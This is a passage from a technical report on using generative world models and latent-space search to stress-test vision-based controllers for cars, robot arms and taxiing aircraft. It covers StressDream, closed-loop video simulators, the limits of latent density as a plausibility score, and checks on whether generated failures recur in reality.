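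Over 20 runs of each task, the controller trained this way succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 39% for one trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights. Success rose on every task. Both controllers were fine-tuned, so the whole gain comes from how the demonstrations were weighted.

Steering may not have been needed to choose these demonstrations. A person watching the recordings might also have noticed which pours nearly missed the bowl, and sampling videos without steering might have identified some of the same demonstrations. Seo and colleagues compared their weights only with equal weights, not with either alternative. Still, the result is hard to explain if the alarms were mostly noise, because discarding good demonstrations at random should not help a controller that has only 40 per task.

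### Can a learned model show a crash?

Baresi and colleagues objected that a simulator trained on ordinary driving cannot show a car crashing. Seo and colleagues tested almost exactly this claim by steering two versions of Vista towards a collision. The original had not been trained on collisions, while the other was one they had fine-tuned on a mixture of driving data that included dashcam recordings of crashes.

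Steering could not make the original video model show a crash. Its steered videos matched the description of a collision less well than random videos from the fine-tuned version. In one scene, the original model's video had the other car vanish as the two cars were about to meet, while the fine-tuned version showed the collision.

So the objection holds for the original model. A search with that model would have found no crashes, and a tester could easily have taken this as evidence that the plan was safe. But the fine-tuned version answers the objection, since training on some crash footage was enough to let the search find collisions, without anyone having to write a physics engine.

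The failures the search can find still depend on which crashes people have filmed. The 200 test collisions came from the same dashcam collection as the crash footage used for fine-tuning, so success on them is little evidence that the search would find other kinds of crash, such as one caused by a lorry shedding its load. The robot tests have the same limit, because Ctrl-World was trained on recorded failures of every task. In both cases, StressDream found new situations in which kinds of failure already in the data could happen, which is useful but narrower than discovering new kinds of failure.

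The penalty doesn't help with this, because it only keeps the video among those the model would ordinarily generate. If the model sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere when the noise is ordinary, the search can exploit that. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the search sometimes raises the vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing the video. Without a simulator's coordinates to check, the judgment of whether the controller failed depends on that score.

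### A fixed plan instead of a running controller

StressDream takes a fixed sequence of actions that a controller might have produced and generates video to find how badly those actions could turn out. It does not run the controller while it generates the video, so in this report's terms it finds failures of a plan, not closed-loop failures.

Suppose the steered video shows the car ahead braking one second in. The tested car follows its plan for another 1.5 seconds, covering about 21 m at 50 km/h, and hits the car ahead. A working controller would have seen the brake lights and slowed down, so we may learn nothing from this failure about the system that will be on the road. The test can also miss real failures. If the controller would have mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian in the second frame, StressDream can't reveal the mistake, because the controller never receives that frame.

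The problem is smaller for a robot arm that carries out several actions between camera observations. Seo and colleagues have π0.5 carry out 16 actions before each new observation, and once the bag has left the gripper, no correction can undo the spill.

Running the controller between pieces of video would close the loop, but steering Vista takes half an hour per 2.5 seconds of video, so a 20-second drive would take about four hours. The controller could also react only eight times, unless the model generated shorter pieces.

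### Closed loops without steering

Google DeepMind and several driving companies have built the other half. They run the controller on generated video, but leave the noise to chance.

Google DeepMind's system uses the video model Veo 2 to generate the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of a controller on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the model and on real robots, and people judged each video. The model ranked the eight versions accurately. The researchers also edited the opening image to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and set up the same changes in reality. For their best controller, the predicted success rates under these changes correlated with the real ones at 0.86. Soft toys lowered success the least and unfamiliar objects the most. The videos also showed why the controller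 failed. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar object, a banana, instead.

The predicted success rates were all lower than the real ones, probably because the model handles contact with small objects poorly, and a glitch mid-grasp will usually turn a success into a failure but seldom the reverse. The low predictions seem to contradict the claim that sampled futures are optimistic, but a world model can underestimate success on average and still miss the rare accident that a particular plan could cause.

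To look for dangerous behaviour, Choromanski and colleagues searched over scenes instead of noise. They generated pairs of images and requests, then used a language model to keep those in which the request was ambiguous, the scene contained a hazard, and the danger was not apparent from the image or the request alone. They left out requests that anyone could recognise as unsafe in advance, such as pouring bleach on a computer. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on how the robot moves, so these are the ones worth running the controller on.

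The driving companies have larger models but have published less evidence that the results match real driving. Waymo (2026) describes a model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates camera and lidar data. Waymo's engineers can change the car's route, the other traffic or the weather, and the announcement's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. They can also replay a real drive to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The announcement includes many videos but no figures on how often the simulated outcomes are correct. The British company Wayve presented *GAIA-2* (2025) as a way to simulate common and rare scenes for several cameras at once. According to a trade press report by James (2025), Wayve later released a successor, GAIA-3, built specifically to evaluate driving systems.

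In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, tracks the road and every vehicle and pedestrian. OmniDreams generates the camera images from their outlines, a text description and its own earlier frames. The images go to Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's driving controller. OmniDreams generates frames in batches of 8 for one camera, or 16 per camera for four, and the controller's path has to stay fixed during each batch. At 30 frames a second, a batch lasts 0.27 or 0.53 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 or 7 m.

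OmniDreams is called a world model, but by this report's division it is closer to the renderers of the previous section, because AlpaSim decides where everything moves. It also has a memory that keeps the scene consistent. One advantage of leaving movement to AlpaSim is that collisions can again be determined from coordinates.

The model's images also get worse during a run. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video, where lower is better, the best version scored 95.5 over the first five seconds of a 20-second run and 268.4 over the last five, so late failures deserve more suspicion than early ones. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes another driving world model connected to a later version of Alpamayo, explains why closed loops are prone to this. The controller reacts to generated images and the model builds on its own earlier output, so both move away from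 what was recorded.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested whether the world model itself causes failures. When the simulated car followed the path a human driver had taken, it got through all 90 recorded events. When the planner received generated versions of real frames instead of the originals, its planned position four seconds ahead shifted by a median of only 15 cm, and it made the same stop-or-go choice on 99.0% of frames.

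Other developers would do well to copy both checks, but a failure search would test the model harder. A failing car leaves the area covered by the recordings, which a human's path does not. An optimiser would also steer the search towards the 1% of frames on which the planner's decision changes.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows how the evidence is weaker without such a check. Xiaomi trained a driving policy inside its world model, then compared it with a leading alternative on 1,000 scenes in the same world model. The new policy was better at staying within the permitted driving area, but part of its lead may come from having been trained on that model's images.

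Speed is no longer the main obstacle to combining a closed loop with steering. OmniDreams generates 68 frames a second for one camera on a single GB300 processor, so a 20-second drive takes about nine seconds. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a seven-camera model that works frame by frame and needs only one denoising step. Using one step avoids the long chain of steps that made the full gradient hard to compute for Vista. Seo and colleagues expect faster models of this kind to make their method quicker and more accurate.

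The harder choice is how much of the scene the noise should control. In Vista, the noise can make the car ahead brake. In OmniDreams, AlpaSim has already set how other road users move, so steering the noise could make a pedestrian harder to see but could not make one step into the road.

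## Whether the latent prior says how plausible a failure is

A tester who has found a failing run will want to know how likely it is. The generator seems to supply the answer, because its latent prior gives every code a probability density. The tester can add up the log densities of the codes in a run,

score = log p(z₀) + log p(z₁) + … + log p(z_T)

and report the failing run with the highest score as the most plausible one. This is adaptive stress testing with latent codes as the disturbances.

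The score makes sense when p describes something measurable. In one example from *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), random forces push a cart that is balancing a pole, and p is the natural distribution of those forces. Lee and colleagues build p from expert knowledge or learn it from data. Engineers instead pick a latent prior before training, usually a bell curve or a uniform distribution, because it is easy to sample.

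### Adding up densities over a run

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a density must be integrated over a region to give a probability. The density's value depends on the units of measurement, so the densities of runs with different lengths cannot be compared directly.

Changing the units of the noise can change which of two failures has the higher log-likelihood when the failures differ in length. This happens with the taxiing failures that Julian and colleagues found using pixel noise. Their published log-likelihoods fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 in brightness, with the noise measured in standard deviations. Each step then adds −4.84 at a noise strength of 0.028 and −8.92 at 0.04. The 26-step failure at 0.028 totals −125.8 and the 11-step failure at 0.04 totals −98.1, so the shorter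 run looks more likely. If we measure the same noise in brightness instead, every step gains 4.61, the totals become −6.1 and −47.5, and the longer run looks more likely.

When both runs are scored over the same 26 steps, with zero noise after the failure, the short run ranks first regardless of the units.

The sum also assumes that the codes are independent from one step to the next. Suppose the runway is wet in 1% of runs and stays wet throughout each of them. A tester who treats the 30 steps of a wet run as independent calculates its probability as 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰, instead of 1%.

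With a uniform prior, all runs of the same length get the same score, so the score can't rank them by plausibility. Ma and colleagues note that generators for vision-based controllers typically have a uniform prior, and the taxiing GAN does too. Its codes fill a 2-by-2 square, so every code has a density of 1/4 and adds −1.39 to the score. Every 30-step run scores −41.6 and every 10-step run −13.9, regardless of the images generated. Restricting the square to ±0.8 changes these numbers but still gives all the remaining codes equal density.

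Switching to a Gaussian prior does not help. Suppose an engineer puts a small function in front of the taxiing GAN that converts each Gaussian number into a uniform one. The combined generator produces each picture as often as before, but its prior is now Gaussian, so codes near the middle of the square rank as more plausible than the rest only because of the conversion.

A uniform prior does give probabilities for sets of codes. If the failing codes fill 3% of the square, a code drawn at random has a 3% chance of causing a failure.

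### The densest code is not a typical one

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. The sequences people see have about 600 heads, because vastly more sequences have about that many.

Gaussian codes behave in the same way. For a code of D numbers whose distance from the origin is r,

log p(z) = −(D/2) log 2π − r²/2

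which is highest at the origin. But the volume available at radius r grows as r to the power D − 1, so the probability of drawing a code at that radius is proportional to

r^(D−1) × e^(−r²/2)

The density of the radius peaks very close to √D. For the 16,384 noise values of Stable Diffusion, √D is 128, and the radius of a random draw has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Nearly all draws therefore lie in a thin shell, called the typical set. The log density at the origin is 128²/2 = 8,192 higher than on the shell, a ratio of about 10³⁵⁵⁸, yet a random draw practically never lands near the origin.

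Log density is a poor guide to plausibility even among ordinary draws. Its standard deviation is about 90, so two random codes typically differ in density by a factor of more than 10⁴³, though neither is a more unusual draw than the other.

An optimiser that maximises log density while making sure the run still fails will shrink the code towards the origin. The images get worse as the density rises, because the generator was trained on noise from the shell. Seo and colleagues show examples from a driving model in which noise closer to the origin makes people blur or turn into vehicles.

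The highest density among failing codes can be informative when the code has only a few numbers. If a flat boundary separates the failing codes from the rest, the distance from the origin to the nearest failing code determines the failure probability. This probability is about 1 in 740 at a distance of 3 and about 1 in 32,000 at a distance of 4. The same formula holds for a code of 16,384 numbers, but the nearest failing code lies deep inside the shell, where the generator was not trained and may produce a meaningless picture.

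### Checking that noise looks like a random draw

StressDream therefore uses a plausibility penalty that combines three checks, rather than rewarding high density. Each check compares a property of the noise with what would be expected from a random draw.

The norm check penalises (r − √D)², where r is the radius of the noise, and the program also rescales the noise whenever r differs from √D by more than 3. This catches noise that is too strong or too weak overall, including the origin. Xia and colleagues fix the radius at 128, so all their textures have the same latent density and cannot be ranked by it.

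A code of 16,384 ones also has a radius of exactly 128, but it fails the isotropy check. The check shuffles the entries, cuts them into blocks of k numbers, and averages the products of entries within a block over all the blocks. In random noise, an entry times itself averages about 1 and the product of two different entries averages about 0, whereas in the code of ones both averages are 1.

The spectrum check detects patterns that shuffling destroys. Suppose we sort an ordinary draw from its smallest value to its largest and write it back into the grid in that order. The norm is unchanged because the values are the same, and the draw still passes the isotropy check because shuffling makes it look random again. But the noise now runs smoothly from dark to light. The spectrum check uses a Fourier transform to split the noise into coarse and fine patterns, then penalises differences in average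 power between frequency bands. Random noise has roughly the same average power in each band, while the sorted draw has almost all of its power in the coarsest.

Such patterns affect the generator's output. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, gave an image model noise with the right distribution of values but the wrong spectrum, and its picture of a car was visibly degraded. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) found that optimising noise mostly changed the lowest third of its frequencies, although the values stayed Gaussian. It also found that starting from noise with extra low-frequency power produced more varied images, so a strict spectrum check may exclude some useful images.

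Seo and colleagues removed the checks one at a time in their toy car test. With all three checks, the distance from the training pictures was 172. It rose to 206 without the norm check and to 187 without the isotropy check, but stayed at 172 without the spectrum check. The toy model's noise had only 1,024 numbers, so the spectrum check may matter more in a large video model.

No short list of checks catches every implausible code. For example, a code whose entries are each set to +1 or −1 by coin toss passes all three checks, but the average fourth power of its entries is 1, compared with 3 for Gaussian noise. Hwang and colleagues' method can include a check on such averages. They also found that density is misleading for the spectrum. Maximising the likelihood of each frequency's strength pushes all the strengths to the same value, whereas in real noise they vary widely. They therefore compare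 the average strength over groups of 16 frequencies with the expected average.

The checks can reject noise that the generator was never trained on, but they cannot be used to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred failure from a one-in-a-billion one. Suppose a controller fails whenever the noise contains a particular faint pattern at a strength of 6 standard deviations or more, which happens in about one draw in a billion. Adding that pattern to an ordinary draw increases the radius from 128 to about 128.14, well within its normal spread, and the other two checks would probably fail to detect it too.

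### From the density of codes to the density of images

Even in low dimensions, an image can have a different density from its code. Suppose a one-number code z is uniform between 0 and 1, and the generator turns it into a runway picture of brightness z². The generator squeezes the codes near 0 into a narrow range of dark pictures and spreads those near 1 over a wider range of bright ones, so half the codes give a brightness below 0.25. The density of pictures is 5 at a brightness of 0.01 and 0.5 at a brightness of 1, a tenfold difference, although the codes are equally dense.

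The general rule, for a generator G that has an inverse, is the change-of-variables formula:

p(image) = p(z) / |det J|

J is the matrix of rates at which each number in the image changes with each number in the code, and its determinant measures how much G expands a small volume around z. Ranking failures by p(z) alone does not account for this expansion.

The formula is unusable for many generators. The taxiing GAN turns two numbers into 128 pixels, so its pictures form a two-dimensional surface in pixel space. Nearly every real photograph lies off that surface, where the density is zero. A diffusion model that adds no fresh noise during sampling has an inverse in principle, but for Stable Diffusion J has 268 million entries. Seo and colleagues note that density estimates for models this large are often intractable or require far too much computation.

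StressDream's gradient shortcut treats J as the same multiple of the identity matrix everywhere. If this were exactly true, ranking codes by density would also rank their images by density, but the model would only be rescaling its input noise and shifting it by a fixed amount, so every image would look like random noise. The shortcut can still point the search in a useful direction, but it does not justify using a code's density as a plausibility score.

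### What normalizing flows can and cannot do

A normalizing flow is a generator built from a chain of simple, invertible layers so that the formula is easy to use. A common type of layer splits its input in two, leaves one half unchanged and uses it to determine how to transform the other. This makes the layer easy to invert and its determinant easy to compute. Because every layer can be inverted and the log determinants of the layers add up to that of the whole chain, the engineer can turn any image or state into its code and calculate its exact density under the model.

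Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, used this to estimate failure probabilities. Importance sampling draws samples from a proposal q that favours failures, then corrects for the bias by weighting each one:

failure probability ≈ average of (1 if the sample fails, 0 if not) × p/q

They trained flows on the outcomes of simulated runs of a small robot, a drifting racing car and an F-16 fighter jet with an automatic system that pulls it out of a dive. For each system, they mapped example failures into the latent space and enclosed them in the smallest possible ellipsoids. The cross-entropy method then moved the proposal towards the ellipsoids, and any sample inside one counted as a failure. For comparison, they ran the same search directly on the outcomes.

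The table gives the error in the estimated failure probability. The last column gives this error for plain random sampling, calculated with the standard formula √((1 − P)/(NP)), where P is the true failure probability and N is the number of samples the latent search used.

| System | True failure probability | Samples, latent search | Error, latent search | Error, direct search | Typical error, plain random sampling |
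|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot (3 numbers) | 0.72% | 6,600 | +46% | −92% | 14% |
| Racing car (8 numbers) | 0.62% | 39,900 | −4% | −96% | 6% |
| F-16 (12 numbers) | 0.43% | 400,000 | −61% | −100% | 2% |

The latent search did much better than the direct search and needed fewer samples. For the F-16, 58% of real failures had a latent-search sample nearby, compared with 4% for the direct search.

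But plain random sampling would probably have been more accurate than either for the robot and the F-16, because these failures are not very rare. Training the F-16 flow took a million simulated runs, which would already have contained about 4,300 failures. The method is more attractive when a tester wants to reuse one flow for several definitions of failure, an advantage that Kruse and colleagues mention.

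None of these experiments used images, and the F-16 estimate was 61% too low with only 12 numbers. The weights p/q are a serious obstacle for an image generator. If the proposal for 16,384 noise values is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9 in each entry instead of 1, the weights commonly vary by factors of tens of millions, so a few samples determine the estimate.

### High density for unfamiliar images

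An exact image density could also serve as a plausibility score, in place of a latent density. Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether such densities can recognise unfamiliar images. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the density of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN.

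Nalisnick and colleagues expected the house numbers to get a lower density than the new CIFAR-10 photographs, but the house numbers got a higher one. The results are in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap amounts to a density ratio of about 10⁹⁹⁴ in favour of the house numbers. A VAE and a PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time, had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not fix it.

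Bits per dimension can be read as the size of a compressed file. At these rates, a typical photograph takes about 1,330 bytes and a house number about 920. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) confirmed the result for PixelCNN models and notes that a model trained on one collection may compress another better than its own. House numbers are easier to compress because they have less contrast and variety than the photographs. Images of a single flat colour scored better still, at 0.589 bits per dimension, and making images greyer raised their density.

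Nalisnick and colleagues also split the density into a latent part and a volume part. The latent part was slightly lower for house numbers, as one would hope, but the volume part outweighed it. Latent density alone can also be higher for unfamiliar images. This happened with house numbers in a version of Glow that they built to expand every region by the same factor, so that latent density and image density give the same ranking.

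For a runway, a search for the densest failure would probably drift towards flat, low-contrast pictures. Some of these might show real fog, but a blank grey picture would have an even higher density.

*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) found that the density a model assigns to unfamiliar images also depends on the choice of prior. It describes a later proposal by Nalisnick's group to test whether an image lies in the model's typical set, instead of whether its density is high. That test could flag an image that is unusually easy to compress, but like the noise checks, it does not measure how often a failure will happen.

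### Three meanings of "likely"

When a tester calls a failure likely, the word can refer to three different quantities:

- Its probability under the prior is the share of randomly drawn codes that lead to it.
- Its probability under the training data is how common such scenes are in the collection from which the generator learned.
- Its frequency in operation is how often the controller will meet it in service.

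A view's probability under the prior matches its frequency in the data only if the generator has learned the data well. The taxiing generator that suffered mode collapse drew the runway only as it looks between two dashes. That view had a probability of nearly 100% under the prior but was much less common in the data.

The second and third differ because nobody collects training images in proportion to how often similar scenes occur in service. Seo and colleagues trained their robot model on both successes and failures of each task so that it could generate videos of spills. If half the recordings of a task showed a spill, a well-trained model would show spills in about half its random videos, however rarely the robot spilled anything in service.

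A tester who knows how often each condition occurs in service can correct for the difference:

failure rate in operation = sum over conditions of (share in operation × failure rate in that condition)

In a hypothetical example for the taxiing aircraft, the generator was trained mostly on clear-weather images, but the airport is in a rainy place.

| Condition | Share of generated runs | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 generated runs | Share in operation | Failures per 10,000 runs in operation |
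|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, high sun | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 60% | 6 |
| Low sun | 15% | 2% | 30 | 5% | 10 |
| Wet runway at night | 5% | 3% | 15 | 35% | 105 |

By the generator's figures, low sun causes the most failures, so an engineer would fix it first. In operation, wet nights cause ten times as many failures as low sun, and the overall failure rate is 1.21% instead of 0.53%. Both calculations use the same controller and images.

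The correction assumes that the generated wet nights resemble real ones closely enough to give the right failure rate. It also needs runs from every condition. If the generator never produces fog, the tester has no failure rate for fog.

### What data would calibrate a score

A score is calibrated if events it assigns a probability of 1 in 100 happen about once in 100 runs. The frequency of each condition is the easiest part to measure. Weather records show how often the runway is wet, and the flight schedule and the runway's direction determine how often the sun is low and straight ahead. Combinations of conditions also have to be counted, since rain is more common at some times of day than at others.

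The tester also needs a random sample of images from ordinary service. Engineers tend to save recordings in which something interesting happened, so relying on those would make trouble look more common than it is. With a random sample and an encoder, the tester could convert real images to latent codes and fit a distribution to those codes to replace the original prior. The new distribution would still have to cover whole runs, so that a runway that is wet in one image is still wet in the next.

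The hardest part is checking the predicted failures against real outcomes. To measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10%, a tester needs around 100 failures, or a million runs. Data on smaller errors is much easier to collect. An aircraft with accurate satellite positioning can record how far off the controller's position estimate is for every image, so a few hundred taxi runs would yield thousands of measurements. The tester could then check whether errors of 1 or 2 m are as common on real images as the score predicts, but would still have to extrapolate to the errors of 10 m or more that take the aircraft off the runway.

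## Whether failures on generated images happen on real ones

A failure on a generated image of a wet night matters only if the controller would also fail on a real one. There is good reason to doubt that it would, because the search keeps any image that makes the controller fail, and a centreline that the generator drew badly can do that as easily as a wet runway.

Suppose one generated run in 1,000 has badly flawed images, and the controller fails in half of those runs but in only one in 10,000 of the others. Flawed images then cause five out of six failures, even when the tester draws codes at random. If engineers cut the controller's failure rate on the other runs to one in 100,000, flawed images cause 98% of the remaining failures. An optimiser will probably raise that share further, because many of the codes with the smallest margins will give flawed images. The method would therefore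 become less reliable as the controller gets closer to being good enough to use.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) cite one of their earlier experiments, in which the images that fooled a good network were more likely to be unrecognisable than those that fooled a poor one.

### Three kinds of false failure

The generator may draw something that nobody would accept as a runway, for example because the centreline forks and fades into the grass. The controller's response to such an image is no evidence of how it would respond to a real runway.

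A generated image may show a convincing runway from a different position than its label gives. Suppose one latent code makes the generator always draw the view from 10 m too far to one side. Even a flawless controller will steer the other way until the image shows the aircraft on the centreline, when the aircraft is actually at the runway's edge.

A valid image, one that people accept and that shows the right state, may also carry traces of the generator, such as asphalt that is slightly too smooth or a faint repeating texture. A person sees nothing wrong, but a network trained on camera images may respond quite differently than it would to a real image of the same state.

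### Lost labels in tests of classifiers

Riccio and Tonella did the founding study of the first two problems, running five test generators against networks that classify handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad is Kang and colleagues' latent search, with a GAN replacing the VAE for photographs. Feature Perturbations alters the output of a GAN's early layers, and DeepJanus redraws digits as vector graphics. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of the digit 5 for each of the two digit tasks, and all but DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified images of a pizza.

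A total of 220 people took part, and two of them judged each image. They either chose a class or said that the image did not belong to the domain, and Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed. The table gives the share of images that people recognised, followed by the share of recognised images that still showed the intended object.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
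|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Sinvad's house-number images are the worst case for latent search. They look fine, and people recognised 90% of them, but only about 6 of the 74 images on which the assessors agreed still showed a 5. Most of the others had turned into another digit, so a classifier was correct not to label them as a 5.

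The study also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, which was first developed for self-driving cars. Both train a VAE on the classifier's training images and reject any image the VAE reconstructs badly. Their verdicts matched human judgments 78% of the time. Neither can detect when an image no longer matches its label, because a well-drawn 1 reconstructs just as well as a well-drawn 5. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers.

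Both validators also accepted every photograph, including four of Sinvad's that people could not recognise as real objects. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, DAIV accepted all 18 images that people rejected and rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted, apparently because DeepXplore had lightened the black background. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) outperforms single-measure validators by combining several measures and using active learning, in which a program chooses images for people to label.

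### Comparing VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

Riccio and Tonella's tools differ in their search methods as well as their generators. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used the same evolutionary search with a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion on five tasks, for 15 generators in total. Each search started from a latent code whose image the classifier labelled correctly and stopped at the first image it misclassified. Then 364 people judged the results.

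The table shows, for the larger of two search steps, how many misclassified pictures people confirmed were recognisable and still showed the right object.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs (ten classes) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Large photographs, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
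| Large photographs, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

People confirmed only a third of the apparent failures overall. GANs did best on digits and diffusion models on photographs. VAEs struggled to produce usable starting images for large photographs, and the classifier recognised only 14 of their 100 initial teddy bears. A car's camera images are more like photographs, which favours diffusion models, but the taxiing controller's 8 × 16 greyscale images are closer to handwritten digits.

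Maryam and colleagues found no clear sign that larger search steps made the pictures worse. The diffusion model's house numbers may be an exception, since 15 of 66 were confirmed at the smaller step and 4 of 95 at the larger one.

The GANs received the intended class as an input and the diffusion models received it as text, much as a taxiing generator receives the aircraft's state. Both kinds of model still produced images that no longer showed the intended class. People recognised 82 of the diffusion model's 87 teddy bear pictures as showing something real, but only 46 of them still showed a teddy bear.

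Image editors have the same problem to a smaller degree. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to change an image's caption and a diffusion model to redraw the image to match. People accepted 299 of 300 randomly chosen results, but only 82.7% of those that a classifier got wrong. These two figures are inconsistent, although the gap between them looks like the selection effect that the sceptic predicts. The classifier got 53% of all the edited images wrong, so if 17% of those were bad, the random sample should have contained about 28 bad images, not one. The two surveys probably applied different standards. The lower figure is the better one to use because it comes from the failures.

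The same study edited driving scenes. Assessors agreed that the edits had preserved nearly all the roads and every vehicle, but pedestrians had disappeared from two of the 13 pictures that originally showed them. The tested network's error rate for pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points on the edited images, though some of those errors may be cases where the edit had removed the pedestrian.

### What carries over to control

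The percentages were measured on classifiers and do not predict how often a closed-loop failure will be false. However, the mechanism that makes generated images lose their labels also applies to controllers. The easiest way to stop a classifier from recognising a 5 is often to generate an image of something else. Likewise, the easiest way to make the taxiing controller steer as if it were 5 m off the centreline is to generate the view from that position.

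It is also harder to notice in control tasks that a generated image no longer matches its label. Anyone can see that a 5 has become a 1, but a runway centreline can shift sideways by a metre without being noticed. Riccio and Tonella suggest extending their study to steering by counting any error above a threshold as a failure. On single images, the tester could then ignore shifts well below the threshold. In closed loop, a small shift still matters because it adds to the controller's own error. If the generated view is off by 4 m and the network misjudges the image by 6 m in the same direction, the aircraft ends up at the runway's edge, where neither error alone would have taken it.

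Closed-loop testing filters out many image flaws that appear in only some frames, but it does not filter out the effect of a fixed latent code that shifts the view in every frame of a run.

Control has one advantage, which is that the state can be measured from the image. Someone can mark the runway's edges in a generated picture and calculate where the camera must have been. The segmentation check on repainted roads does a rougher version of this automatically.

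### The same state, drawn again

People cannot see most generator traces, so surveys provide little evidence about them. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement. It studies LeWorldModel, a robot world model that turns each image into a vector of 192 numbers and predicts future vectors instead of future pictures. The robot receives an image of its goal and chooses the actions whose predicted vector is closest to that image's vector.

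In one task, a simulated arm has to reach the pose shown in a goal image. Bhosikar and colleagues replaced that image with a new rendering of the same physical state, but their renderer drew the squares of the checkerboard floor slightly shifted. Planning success fell from 56.0% to 27.3% over 150 episodes. When they changed the camera frames instead of the goal image, success fell to 30.0%.

This happened because the shifted floor moved the vector farther than a real arm movement of 23° did, by a squared distance of 223 compared with 193. In a separate test on the same task, random pixel noise of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 barely affected success, so how the pixels change matters more than whether they change.

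The experiment shows that a rendering difference irrelevant to the task can halve a controller's success rate even when the state is exactly right. In the study's three other tasks, the new renderings matched the old ones almost perfectly. The study used an ordinary renderer rather than a learned generator, so it does not measure how often GANs or diffusion models cause such failures.

It also shows that whether a failure counts as false depends on where the robot will work. The failure is an artefact of the renderer if the floor never changes, but if the owner might move the robot to another room, the renderer has accidentally exposed a real weakness.

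### Replaying failures in the real world

The most direct way to check whether a generated failure is real is to set up the scene physically and run the controller. Both of the dangerous mistakes in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* happened again with real props. Because these are published examples rather than a random sample of what the search found, they show that generated failures can be real but not what share of them are. Majumdar and colleagues used their hardware trials to check predicted success rates, not to replay individual failures. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found object shapes that make grasping controllers fail in simulation and confirmed the effect on real robots, but it changed the objects themselves, so it did not test the realism of generated images.

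*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) comes closer to the right design. The researchers randomly drew 53 rendered scenes from the search's failures and passes and rebuilt each one in a real car. The tested model describes the inside of a car and does not steer it. In 89% of comparisons between the rendered and real scenes, it got the same features right or wrong.

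A tester needs to know what share of the failures found on rendered images recur in the real car. Agreement of 89% does not measure this, because it counts passes as well as failures. Suppose that a model fails on rendered images in 11 of 100 comparisons but gets all 100 right in the real car. Agreement is then 89%, even though none of the failures recurred.

*RealEngine* (2025) compared driving models on real scenes and on reconstructions of the same scenes. The models' scores differed by only about 1% between the two, but the comparison left out every sequence with a score of zero. A planner can score zero by causing a collision or leaving the road, so this probably excluded many of the runs that matter most to a failure search.

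### Filtering out bad videos

Rebuilding scenes is slow, so researchers want a program to discard false failures first. In *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation*, Oh and Yun (2026) score videos by how well their frames fit together as views of one solid scene. They generated 30 videos for each of five robot tasks and compared the ten most consistent, the ten least consistent and ten new random ones with the real robot's results.

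Filtering the videos for consistency barely improved predictions of the robot's real success rate on individual tasks. Predictions were off by an average of 18 percentage points with consistent videos and 20 with random ones. For stacking cups, the filter made the prediction worse, at 79% against a real rate of 45%, though each real rate comes from only ten trials. Averaged across tasks, the robot succeeded in 74.6% of the consistent videos and 66.2% of the random ones, compared with 79.0% in reality. The least consistent videos, at 70.2%, were also closer to reality than the random ones.

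The score is also misleading when the robot misses the object altogether. Without contact, nothing in the video distorts, so it counts as highly consistent. In a failure search, the filter therefore favours complete misses over other kinds of failure.

A vision-language model can check for specific faults instead. In *RoboWorld* (2026), such a model gives a separate score to videos in which an object falls apart or changes shape after the robot touches it. The model caught some of these videos, but it also rated some videos as successes or near-successes when the scene had hardly changed.

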